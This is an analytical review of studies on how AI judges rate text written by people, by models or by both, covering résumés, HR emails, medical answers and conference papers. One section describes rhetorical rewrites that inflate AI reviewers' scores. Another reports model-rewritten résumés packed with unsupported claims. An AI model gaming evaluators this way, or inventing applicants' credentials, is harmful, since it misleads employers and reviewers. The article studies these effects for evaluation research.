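The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama is a better candidate for self-preference. DeepSeek favoured its own new summaries by 69 points, while Llama favoured DeepSeek's by 7. One of them may have favoured its own text, or Llama may have been poor at telling the summaries apart, since its choices between new summaries were close to even against both rivals. A third judge could have settled this, but every pair a judge read in the experiment included its own text. Adjusting for style also shrinks DeepSeek's gap from 69 points to 16, so most of its preference was for measurable features of the text.

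None of the self-preference estimates between models was statistically significant when measured against the human annotators. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47. There were too few ratings to establish a large bias or rule one out.

Pagan and colleagues ran a fuller version with newer models and cover letters. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every one of 500 candidates, with 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored all the letters from 1 to 10. The nine models' scores largely agreed on which writers' letters were better. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored on average 0.45 points above the other letters for the same candidate, while those by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below.

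Some judges rated their own letters slightly higher. When it could also see the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. Pagan and colleagues call this difference self-preference, but the nine judges together rated those letters 0.10 above average, so only about 0.12 is specific to DeepSeek. The same subtraction leaves 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

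The top writer's advantage in the shared ranking also fell, from 0.45 points to 0.12, when the judges could see the CV. By comparison, the stronger candidates outscored the weaker ones by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters, so their results don't directly correct Xu and colleagues' figures, but they suggest that judges who see only a summary will react to its style much more strongly than judges who see the whole application.

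### From pairs to shortlists

Few employers choose between two versions of the same applicant, so Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. In each run they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human summary and once with one written by the judging model. The judge saw all ten summaries in random order and chose four finalists. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges.

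An unbiased judge would shortlist two human and two machine summaries on average. Averaged over the three judges, the machine summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

Xu and colleagues do not give the formula behind these percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. If 60% is a ratio, the machine versions took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a difference between selection rates, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took 3.5.

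Either way, the figure is hard to apply to a real vacancy. Real applicants apply once, but here every candidate competed against another with the same career, so a slight preference could decide a place, as it could with the paired products. Half the candidates had used the same model as the employer, and nobody had used a different one. The judges again saw only summaries, and the prompt asked for the best fit "for the role" without describing a role. The confidence intervals exclude zero in every occupation, but with about 94 résumés per occupation on average and 150 draws from each, the runs often reused the same people.

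No employer took part in the simulation, so it does not show who would have got an interview or a job. Evidence from actual hiring is mostly anecdotal. *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?*, an Irish Times commentary from October 2026, argued that the signs point to such a preference and called one law firm's experience revealing, but one firm's experience cannot show how common the preference is.

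Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, tested two recruitment platforms that employers can buy, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group posted invented vacancies for a technologist and a legal officer on both platforms and applied with invented candidates. Generic CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones on both, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

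However, ChatGPT had written those CVs using language from the job advertisement, so a simple keyword filter might also have scored them higher. Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

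## Workplace emails by people, by models and by both

Unlike the résumé experiment, Nguyen and colleagues' study of workplace emails could test for a hybrid advantage. They collected more than 600 emails written for the same five tasks by people, models or both. Their main AI judge usually passed a model's rewrites of people's drafts more often than emails the same model wrote alone.

The emails come from HR Simulator, an online game the researchers built. The player acts as a human-resources officer at an invented company, NeuroGrid, and tries to solve personnel problems by email. OpenAI's GPT-4o decides whether each email worked.

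### The refused private office

The easiest of the five scenarios starts with a message from the player's boss, Brittany, about Sam, a software engineer who is about to join NeuroGrid. Sam had a private office at his last company and wants one at NeuroGrid, but he will be at level 3 and only managers at level 4 and above get them. Brittany wants a warm, professional refusal that doesn't make NeuroGrid look worse than Sam's old employer. She also mentions that the new job pays $200,000 a year, compared with $150,000 at the old one.

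The player's email goes to GPT-4o, which plays Sam. Its instructions describe him as a relaxed Californian who surfs and goes to the gym. If the email refuses the office and gives good reasons, Sam should accept and say he is still excited about the job. If it gives no good reason, he should keep asking. One player gave no reason, writing only "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem". After Sam's reply, GPT-4o adds a note on what he really thinks.

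GPT-4o then judges the attempt. It reads the task, the email and the reply, and gives a pass or a fail. Its instructions for this scenario are that the email should convince Sam he cannot have a private office yet, and that what he actually thinks should matter less. The player sees the result and can try again.

In the other scenarios, the player has to reconcile two feuding colleagues, persuade a remote worker with a newborn to return to the office, find out why a veteran engineer is unhappy, or offer a sacked employee his job back if he recognises what went wrong. In the last two, GPT-4o also narrates the following weeks, because a poor solution may please the recipient at first.

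Because GPT-4o plays every part, an argument that appeals to it can help an email twice, first by persuading it as Sam and then by impressing it as the judge of whether Sam was persuaded.

Some scenarios also have conditions that the writer cannot see. The feuding colleagues are producing an advertisement, and GPT-4o is instructed to have each of them make peace if the email explains the other's view, shows an understanding of their own, suggests cutting the advertisement's content and avoids blaming one side. Equally convincing arguments can also work. The sacked employee has to come up with a concrete plan for improvement himself, so the email passes only if it prompts GPT-4o to invent one. A long email that covers many points is more likely to meet such conditions, whoever wrote it.

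### Who passed

The table shows how often GPT-4o passed each writer's emails across the five scenarios, before any rewriting.

| Writer | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54% |
| Qwen 3 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% |
| People | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

People did worse than Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 but about as well as the other three models, so Nguyen and colleagues' summary that people underperform models is true only of the first two. A judge that passed any fluent machine email would have put all five models well ahead, so GPT-4o's judgements depended on more than machine style.

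GPT-4o also showed no sign of favouring its own emails, which it passed no more often than people's. It could still have a mild self-preference, because it may write poor emails that another judge would have failed even more often. Checking this would require other judges' pass rates for GPT-4o's emails in all five scenarios, but the paper's text gives only one: Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none of GPT-4o's unaided emails about the sacked employee.

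The human figure is the share of attempts that passed, and players who failed could try again. Suppose one player passes on the first attempt and another on the ninth. Both solve the problem, but only two of their ten attempts pass, a rate of 20%. The players who struggle most make the most attempts, which pulls the rate down.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the curt emails in their collection partly to frustration after repeated failure. In a fifth message to the unhappy engineer, one player wrote "adam just tell me what you want man". An HR officer writing to a real employee would probably take more care, but people who try again have seen why they failed, which should help them. It is therefore hard to say whether 23.5% underestimates or overestimates how well people can do.

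The models may also have led because they wrote longer emails than people did. To test this, the researchers took target lengths from the human emails and told the models to aim for them. GPT-4o still passed more emails from the strongest models (30% for Kimi K2 and 14% for Qwen 3) than from people (6%).

These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The test changed only the length of the models' emails, yet the human pass rate fell from 23.5% to 6%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Whatever lowered it may have lowered the models' rates too, so the fall in Kimi K2's rate from 54% to 30% may not be due to length alone. Kimi K2's lead over people is still large, at 24 points. Qwen 3's lead fell from 24.5 points to 8, so length may account for much of its original advantage.

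### What rewriting added

The researchers then had the same five models rewrite people's emails to improve them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the largest gains were in the private office scenario. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o each passed 40% of the time when writing alone and nearly 100% when rewriting a human draft. Both models improved by about as much, so GPT-4o's preference for its own prose cannot explain the gain.

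The stronger models gained too. Kimi K2's pass rate rose by 25 points in the scenario with the feuding colleagues, and Qwen 3's rose by 55 in the one with the unhappy engineer. Nguyen and colleagues call these gains more modest, though 55 points is close to the 60 that the weaker models gained with Sam. They found the smallest advantage in the hardest scenario, which involved the sacked employee.

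Models sometimes did worse when rewriting a human draft than when writing without one. The paper's charts mark these cases, but its text gives figures only for cases where rewriting helped.

The same is true of the figures from three other judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, which the researchers used to check the result.

| Judge | Scenario | Writer | Model alone | Rewritten human draft |
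|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Sacked employee | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Unhappy engineer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | Return to the office | Qwen 3 | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sacked employee | GPT-4o | 0% | 18.75% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Sacked employee | Kimi K2 | 10% | 25% |

Under all four judges, the strongest models' unaided emails passed more often overall than people's, and rewriting generally improved on the human draft. The hybrid advantage, which also requires rewritten emails to beat the model's unaided ones, was less consistent under the three new judges. The researchers described it more cautiously in their ICLR 2026 conference abstract, *Email in the Era of LLMs*, saying that rewriting "can sometimes beat LLM-only" text.

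All five gains in the table start from a low rate. Rewriting helps most where the model does badly alone, which Nguyen and colleagues call the headroom effect. The effect is partly arithmetic, because a model that already passes 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were already close to the maximum in some scenarios.

Headroom also limits what a hybrid advantage means in practice. Each model working from a human draft is compared only with the same model working without one. A person who drafts an email for Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite may do much better than Claude 3.5 Haiku alone, but might have done as well by asking Kimi K2 to write the whole email.

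Small samples could make the headroom effect look larger than it is. Each scenario has 11 kinds of writer (people, five models alone and five models rewriting), so 600 emails spread evenly would give about 11 for each kind of writer in each scenario. A model with a true pass rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of passing at most once in ten attempts. If its rewrites of human drafts pass at that true rate of 30%, the human draft will seem to have added 20 points or more. Anyone who looks for gains where starting rates are low will find some that are due to chance.

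The published percentages suggest samples of about this size. A rate of 18.75% means three passes out of 16, or the same proportion of a larger sample. If Kimi K2's 25% also came from 16 rewritten emails, four passed, and two fewer passes would have lowered the rate to 12.5%, barely above its 10% alone. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise from 10% to 62.5%, or for the two rises from 40% to nearly 100%.

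### What the human draft contributed

If those large gains are real, the human draft contained something the model would not have produced itself. This may have been information about the game rather than good writing.

After a failed attempt, the player sees the recipient's private thoughts. For the feuding colleagues, GPT-4o is instructed to use those thoughts to explain what would change the character's mind, in enough detail for the player to improve the email. For the unhappy engineer, GPT-4o gives a subtle hint after a failed solution about the real problem, a clash between his methodical habits and his younger colleagues' way of working. People who tried again could use what they had learned in the next draft, and a model rewriting that draft would benefit from it.

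Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the models writing alone had the same chance to learn from failure. If they did not, part of the hybrid advantage comes from having played before. This explanation would fit the gains of Kimi K2 with the feuding colleagues and Qwen 3 with the unhappy engineer, the two scenarios whose instructions call for hints. It fits less well with the private office, where GPT-4o had no instruction to give hints and the gains were largest. A fairer comparison would give the model the same feedback without the draft, or use only people's first attempts.

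It is also unclear how much of the draft the model kept. One player wrote to the feuding colleagues that "if you two don't work together, you're both fired", and added a few words about making the advertisement purely visual. The rewritten version mentions the deadline of March 20, which is in Brittany's message but not in the player's email. The model had evidently seen the task as well as the draft, and could have written most of a new email from the task. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, told their models to add nothing. Rewriting in the email study may have been closer to a second attempt at the task, starting from a person's email.

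Gemini 3 Flash scored the tone of the emails from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality. Emails by models clustered at the high end of both scales, while people's emails varied more. Rewriting clearly moved people's emails towards the models' cluster, and those that started furthest away moved most. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that revision by language models also shifts essays strongly in one common direction. Two people checked Gemini 3 Flash's tone scores on only four emails, so there is little evidence that the scores match human opinion.

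The researchers suggest that the change in tone contributes to the hybrid advantage. Tone is a good explanation for why the rewritten drafts beat the originals, because many people had made the right point rudely. But it cannot easily explain why the rewrites also beat the models' own emails, which were already formal and empathetic.

Nguyen and colleagues also see potential in people's curt emails, because models have trouble writing them. They asked Qwen 3 30B, a smaller model than the Qwen 3 in the pass-rate table, to rewrite machine emails with the lowest possible empathy and formality. The results were too polite until the researchers showed the model human examples. The examples lowered the perplexity of people's curt emails for Qwen from 38.96 to 10.80, still well above the figure of about 2.4 for its own attempts at the style.

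Part of that difference arises because Qwen was processing its own output. The emails GPT-4o failed may often have been unfamiliar in this sense, but the researchers did not test whether perplexity predicted the verdicts. A message telling Sam that the office is his problem should fail even if such messages are familiar to the judge.

Bluntness could be useful elsewhere, for example in a complaint to an unresponsive company, and Nguyen and colleagues propose that people and models could write such messages together. But bluntness cannot explain why hybrid emails did better in their game, because rewriting removed it.

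### The tact explanation

Their preferred explanation is tact, meaning how well an email handles a delicate situation without saying too much or causing trouble later. On this account, GPT-4o favours a moderate amount of tact. People's emails have too little and some models' have too much, so a human draft rewritten by a model ends up in between.

The researchers wrote a separate definition of tact for each scenario and had Gemini 3 Flash score every paragraph from 1 to 7. An email's score is the average of its paragraph scores. In Sam's case, a tactful refusal explains the policy briefly and calmly, while a tactless one oversells the open-plan office or offers perks such as noise-cancelling headphones. Any paragraph that mentions Sam's salary gets a 1.

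To find GPT-4o's preferred range, they had it compare each of 66 emails per scenario with ten others. They ranked the emails from these results with the Elo system used in chess, which awards more points for beating a highly rated opponent. The preferred range runs from the lowest to the highest tact score among the top ten emails. The table compares this range with the average tact score for each group of writers. The arrows run from a model's own emails to the human drafts it rewrote.

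| Scenario | GPT-4o's range | People | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private office | 3.17–3.83 | 3.04 | 4.28 → 3.89 | 4.79 → 4.01 | 3.28 → 3.79 | 3.50 → 3.41 |
| Feuding colleagues | 2.44–4.57 | 3.04 | 4.60 → 3.72 | 5.22 → 4.35 | 4.24 → 4.18 | 3.19 → 3.11 |
| Return to the office | 2.60–4.89 | 3.31 | 4.64 → 4.46 | 4.48 → 4.42 | 3.21 → 4.27 | 3.67 → 3.92 |
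| Unhappy engineer | 3.56–4.91 | 3.49 | 4.05 → 4.37 | 4.68 → 4.63 | 4.88 → 4.55 | 4.16 → 4.59 |
| Sacked employee | 2.67–4.86 | 2.50 | 2.93 → 2.45 | 4.04 → 3.59 | 3.39 → 3.38 | 4.51 → 3.22 |

The private office is the researchers' main example. They write that Claude's and Gemini's rewritten emails fall inside the range, with averages of 3.89 and 4.01, but the range ends at 3.83. Both averages did move much closer to it, so a weaker version of the account, in which GPT-4o passes more emails as they approach its preferred level, could still be right. Even that version doesn't easily explain the results for the human drafts. They averaged 3.04, only 0.13 below the range, while Gemini's rewritten emails were further above it, so tact gives little reason for Gemini's versions to do better than the human drafts.

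In the other scenarios, the ranges are so wide that they exclude very little. Of the 20 averages for models writing alone, 16 were already inside the range, so rewriting could not have helped those 16 by bringing them into it. People's emails also averaged inside the range in the scenarios about the feuding colleagues and the return to the office, so they cannot have failed there because they were too tactless overall.

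Tact also doesn't explain the gains of the two strongest models. Qwen 3 gained 55 points with the unhappy engineer, although its own emails were already within the range, though near the top. Kimi K2's average for the feuding colleagues hardly changed, from 3.19 to 3.11, but its pass rate rose by 25 points. GPT-4o is not in the table as a writer, so we can't tell from it whether tact explains GPT-4o's rise from 40% to nearly 100%.

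These are averages, and the individual emails might fit the account better. A group whose average falls inside the range could consist mostly of very tactful and very tactless emails. Comparing tact scores and verdicts email by email would test the account more directly.

The rule about salary makes the scores for the private office harder to interpret. An email with two restrained paragraphs scoring 5 and a third that mentions Sam's pay would average (5 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3.67, well inside GPT-4o's range. GPT-4o may therefore be favouring mentions of the salary rather than moderate tact. Brittany's message had more or less invited the writer to bring up the salary, and human drafts that followed her hint could have led models to include an argument they would otherwise have left out.

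### Weaker and stronger judges

The judges also differed on the salary argument. Nguyen and colleagues compared six models' rankings of the emails and split the models into two groups by their places on LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The weaker group was GPT-4o, Qwen 3 30B and Grok 4 Fast, and the stronger group was GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The weaker judges tended to favour emails that mentioned Sam's higher pay. The stronger ones did not, and Gemini 3 Flash's output described the mention as "slightly condescending and transactional".

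In the return-to-office scenario, one email offered the new father a private room with a crib. GPT-4o praised the email for addressing his needs with childcare resources and private spaces. Gemini 3 Flash described the crib as bizarre in a corporate office and pointed out that the children were at home.

The researchers call this pattern emergent tact. They looked at emails that two judges had ranked at least 20 places apart. Most of these disagreements were between a weaker judge and a stronger one. In three of the five scenarios, the emails that stronger judges preferred scored about a point higher for tact than those that weaker judges preferred. Tact separated the two groups less well in the scenarios about the feuding colleagues and the sacked employee. Across all five scenarios, the gap was 0.43 points. It fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the threshold to ten places and rose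 to 0.76 when they raised it to 30, so larger disagreements tended to involve larger differences in tact.

Politeness scores separated the groups much less clearly, so the stronger judges weren't simply rewarding good manners. Three models gave similar tact scores, with correlations above 0.7 in most comparisons, which shows that the definitions were clear enough to apply consistently. But the researchers may have drawn heavily on the emails and the judges' reactions when writing those definitions. One definition lists "workload physics" as a phrase to avoid, and the researchers presumably found it in an email. If they wrote the definitions after seeing what the stronger judges disliked, it is less surprising that those judges preferred emails that scored well.

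The judges' different preferences for tact matter for the hybrid advantage. In the private office scenario, the emails the stronger judges preferred had an average tact score of about 4.5. Claude's own emails scored 4.28 and Gemini's 4.79, while their rewrites of human drafts scored 3.89 and 4.01. If tact drives the verdicts, starting from a human draft should hurt these two models with a stronger judge, whereas it helped them with GPT-4o. The weaker hybrid advantage under the other judges is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. Nguyen and colleagues write that tact also explains the verdicts of judges that prefer other ranges, but the appendix they cite gives pass rates and no tact scores.

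Stronger judges also agreed with one another more. For this analysis, the researchers used 17 models and compared their pass/fail verdicts two judges at a time. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the two judges always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Small models often disagreed, while pairs of the most advanced models reached about 0.5. If two judges each pass half the emails, they would disagree on about half by chance. An alpha of 0.5 would then mean they disagree on about a quarter, and whether those emails pass would depend on which model is the judge.

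Nguyen and colleagues expect later models to agree more and to converge on a preference for machine-written emails. They base this forecast on the rise in agreement together with the lead that the strongest models had over people under all four judges. The agreement measure alone doesn't show who wrote the emails that both judges passed. The forecast is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't settle whether the preference would be a bias. Better readers should agree more because they notice the same strengths and faults. Models that learned from similar data could also agree because they share mistaken tastes, and a panel of such models would then treat those tastes as quality.

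Only human readers could show which it is, and the study has no human judgements of which emails work. The closest it has is the researchers' own opinion that mentioning Sam's salary is tactless and passive aggressive, which agrees with the stronger judges. *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026) tested how real recipients respond, in a field experiment with 121 employees. A similar test here would send people the unaided, machine-written and rewritten refusals without saying which was which, and ask whether they still wanted the office.

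## What editing adds to a human draft in other settings

In Nguyen and colleagues' email game, models often did better rewriting a person's draft than writing alone. Researchers had looked for such gains before AI judges came into wide use and, on average, had not found them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task.

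### People and AI before the email game

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether people working with AI did better than people alone, which they call augmentation, and whether they did better than both people alone and AI alone, which they call synergy. Synergy corresponds to a hybrid advantage. They measured both with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which allows results in different units to be averaged. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.39 to −0.07).

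About 85% of the results in these experiments came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, the human and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain is based on only 34 of the 370 results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it may be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though. The researchers suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts.

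The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One team's experiments included both cases. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

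The email results only partly fit this pattern, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 outperformed people but still gained from human drafts in some scenarios. The order of work may explain the difference. In more than 95% of the pooled systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and a person who is worse at the task than the AI can spoil a good answer. In the email game, the model wrote the final version and could ignore any faults in the draft.

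### Doctors editing model text

OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical benchmark published in May 2025, includes answers that a model wrote and a doctor then edited, the reverse of the order in the email game. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations, developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against criteria the doctors wrote, about 48,000 across the benchmark. OpenAI had doctors answer some of the questions, either on their own or by improving answers from two generations of its models.

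Doctors writing alone scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When doctors edited answers from the September 2024 models, the edited answers scored higher than both the models' original answers and the ones doctors wrote alone. Editing no longer helped with answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

The newer answers still had room for improvement, since o3 scored only 0.60 on the benchmark as a whole (GPT-4o had scored 0.32 in August 2024). Many criteria were unmet, and the doctors' edits didn't meet enough of them to raise the score. Some of those criteria may reward a kind of thoroughness that doctors don't usually aim for. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the task may suit models better.

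GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors on grades about as well as doctors agreed with each other, so a large error is unlikely. But GPT-4.1 could still have been slightly lenient towards its own answers, and that could matter when judging whether an edit made an answer slightly better or worse.

On a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. The published chart has no score for doctor-edited answers, so it doesn't show whether doctors' edits have become useful again on harder questions.

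Human raters have also scored edited model text above human text. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations written by physicians, by a chatbot, and by physicians revising the chatbot's draft, all for simulated cases of end-of-life care. The revised drafts received the highest ratings for medical validity and empathy. On a five-point scale, they scored 0.3 points higher than the physicians' own texts for validity and 1.1 points higher for empathy. Raters saw only the final texts, so the difference could come from the chatbot's draft, the physicians' changes or working in two stages.

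In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians compared edited summaries of hospital stays that a model had drafted with edited summaries that a physician had drafted. The model-drafted summaries were more complete. The physician-drafted ones were more often free of invented details, although the raters saw no difference in this respect in 64.5% of the 200 comparisons. Overall quality was about the same. Editing had therefore not erased the strengths and weaknesses of the first drafts, so it is plausible that a human draft also leaves something useful behind after a model rewrites it.

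Many studies of assisted writing cannot test for a hybrid advantage. *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease* reports that experts rated AI-assisted instructions at least one point higher than residents' own in 100 of 101 cases. But the study did not include instructions written by the model alone, which might have done as well as the assisted ones.

### Rewrites that add claims

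Job applicants usually start with their own résumé and have a model tailor it to the job. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) simulated what happens when many applicants do this for the same posting. The résumés and postings were real and predated ChatGPT. Three open-weight models rewrote each résumé ten times in succession, using four kinds of prompt and for eight occupations.

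The scorer, which was not an AI judge, measured how similar each résumé was to the job posting, as a stand-in for automated screening. A résumé that resembles the posting scores higher whether or not the applicant could do the job. The scorer takes no instructions and doesn't assess writing quality, so it can't have the kind of preference for machine prose that researchers suspect in AI judges.

Even so, rewriting raised the scores, and a single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Shuffling the ranking at random would have replaced about 75% of them. The rewritten résumés also became more alike.

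Much of the gain came from new content. Pappalardo's check of the rewritten sentences against the original résumés flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported. Removing or replacing that material undid nearly all of the gain in similarity to the job posting. An unsupported sentence may still be true, since an applicant may have a skill that the original left out, but the model had no evidence of it.

More than a third of the original top five still lost their places after this correction. Rewording can evidently reorder candidates without raising their average score much. When several applicants have nearly equal scores, small, uneven changes are enough to alter their order. An employer who verified every claim would therefore remove most of the inflation but not restore the old ranking.

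These results may not carry over to AI judges. Most of Xu and colleagues' judges preferred polished summaries even when the polishing instructions ruled out new claims. Models also don't always invent so much. Chen and Xiao's automatic check passed 505 of 510 résumé versions, though it was much easier to pass than a test that requires support for every sentence in a résumé tailored to a job.

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (2025), a paper on hiring, reports that relevance scores stagnate when a model rewrites a résumé repeatedly, and that some more expensive models raise the scores further than others. Applicants with weaker models may therefore be unable to catch up with those using better ones by rewriting their résumés several times.

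### Edits that keep the content

Editing usually polishes a draft and adds claims at the same time, so either could explain a higher score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tried to vary only the presentation. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each one while preserving its methods and results. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation in one of two opposite directions, such as stating the paper's novelty more assertively or more cautiously. Five models then reviewed the papers without being told which had been rewritten.

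The table gives the average change in overall rating (on a scale up to 10) from the same reviewer's rating of the original.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger, broader or more elaborate | Weaker, narrower or plainer |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
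| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

As the last row shows, making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler had almost no effect. The AI reviewers responded much more to how confidently a paper presented its evidence and novelty. Li and colleagues suspect that the models treat confidence as a sign of scientific merit, which would penalise authors for appropriate caution.

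Average differences of 0.3 points are small, but they can matter near a threshold. Papers that emphasised their evidence more were 13 percentage points more likely to be rated 6 or higher than papers that emphasised it less. A stricter prompt, with instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to changes in presentation.

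The rewriting models kept the content only approximately constant. Automatic checks covered things like citations, equations and code, but the models could still change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Some of the more assertive versions may have gone beyond emphasis and overstated their claims.

The gains also depended on which model did the editing. When the researchers asked for all six kinds of strengthening at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. GPT-5.5 was also one of the reviewers, and under the standard prompt it raised its rating by 0.09 for Opus's versions but not for its own. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

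In another test, the rewriting model reviewed its first rewrite and revised it using that review. On average, this did no better than a second rewrite without feedback. In the email game, feedback from failed attempts is a plausible source of the hybrid advantage. Feedback may help more there because an email writer can use it to make a new offer or argument, while these rewriters could not run a new experiment.

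After rewriting, low initial ratings tended to rise and high ones tended to fall. When the rewrite put more emphasis on evidence, papers that an AI reviewer had first rated 1 to 3 rose by 1.05 points, while those rated 8 to 10 fell by 0.19. This doesn't prove that editing helps weak papers most, because AI ratings vary by chance, and a paper with an unusually low first rating will tend to get a higher one next time even if nobody edits it. Low-rated papers generally rose even when the rewrite made them more cautious. When the researchers grouped the papers by human ratings instead, the weaker papers did not consistently gain more.

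The experiment included no papers written entirely by a model for comparison, and some authors may have used a model for their original submissions. It is good evidence about which edits AI reviewers reward, but it can't show that model-edited human drafts score higher than text written by a human or a model alone.

### How far an edit changes the style

A general preference for machine prose could explain the scores of edited drafts only if editing made them resemble machine prose. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that editing hardly does this by many common measures of style. They compared human texts from five sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts, with texts by eight models. Three of those models also edited 1,000 of the human texts, following 31 instructions that ranged from correcting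 grammar to adding detail.

Two of the 14 features the researchers measured reliably distinguished machine-written text. Its lexical diversity, or variety of vocabulary, was about two standard deviations above the human average, and its entropy, which is higher when a text uses its words more evenly, was about one standard deviation above. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. Its most consistent effect was to reduce the share of content words, as opposed to grammatical words such as "the" and "of". That share does little to identify machine-written text.

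A simple classifier using only these features could almost always tell edited text from machine-written text, but it often confused edited text with human text. Its AUC was 0.98 for edited against machine-written text and 0.80 for edited against human text. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

This makes it even less likely that hybrid text scores higher because judges prefer machine prose, which was already an unlikely explanation. A judge that rewarded high lexical diversity and entropy should score the edited draft well below the model's unaided text and close to the human original.

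An AI judge may still notice things other than the 14 features. EditLens, a detector built on a language model, reads the text itself instead of those features, and its better version separated edited from human text with an AUC of 0.97. Editing therefore leaves detectable traces, and a judge that also reads the text could respond to them. But EditLens was trained to find these traces, unlike the judges, so its success doesn't show that judges respond to them.

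The amount of editing also matters. Shan and colleagues asked for changes to about 30%, 50% or 70% of a text, and the more a model changed, the easier the edit was to detect. Rewriting in the email game was probably heavier. It clearly moved people's emails towards the models' formal and empathetic tone, which is not one of the 14 features. So an edited email could keep a fairly human vocabulary pattern and still sound like a model to a judge.

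The contrast may also be smaller for newer models. The classifier distinguished human text from machine text with at least 92% accuracy for seven of the eight main models, but only 79% for GPT-5.4-mini and 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. The editing experiments included neither model.

### Readers of edited LinkedIn posts

If editing simply made writing better, human readers should notice some improvement. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, using six real posts from before 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, each edited every post with four prompts. Each of the 214 participants rated one original post and edited versions of three others, without being told that AI was involved.

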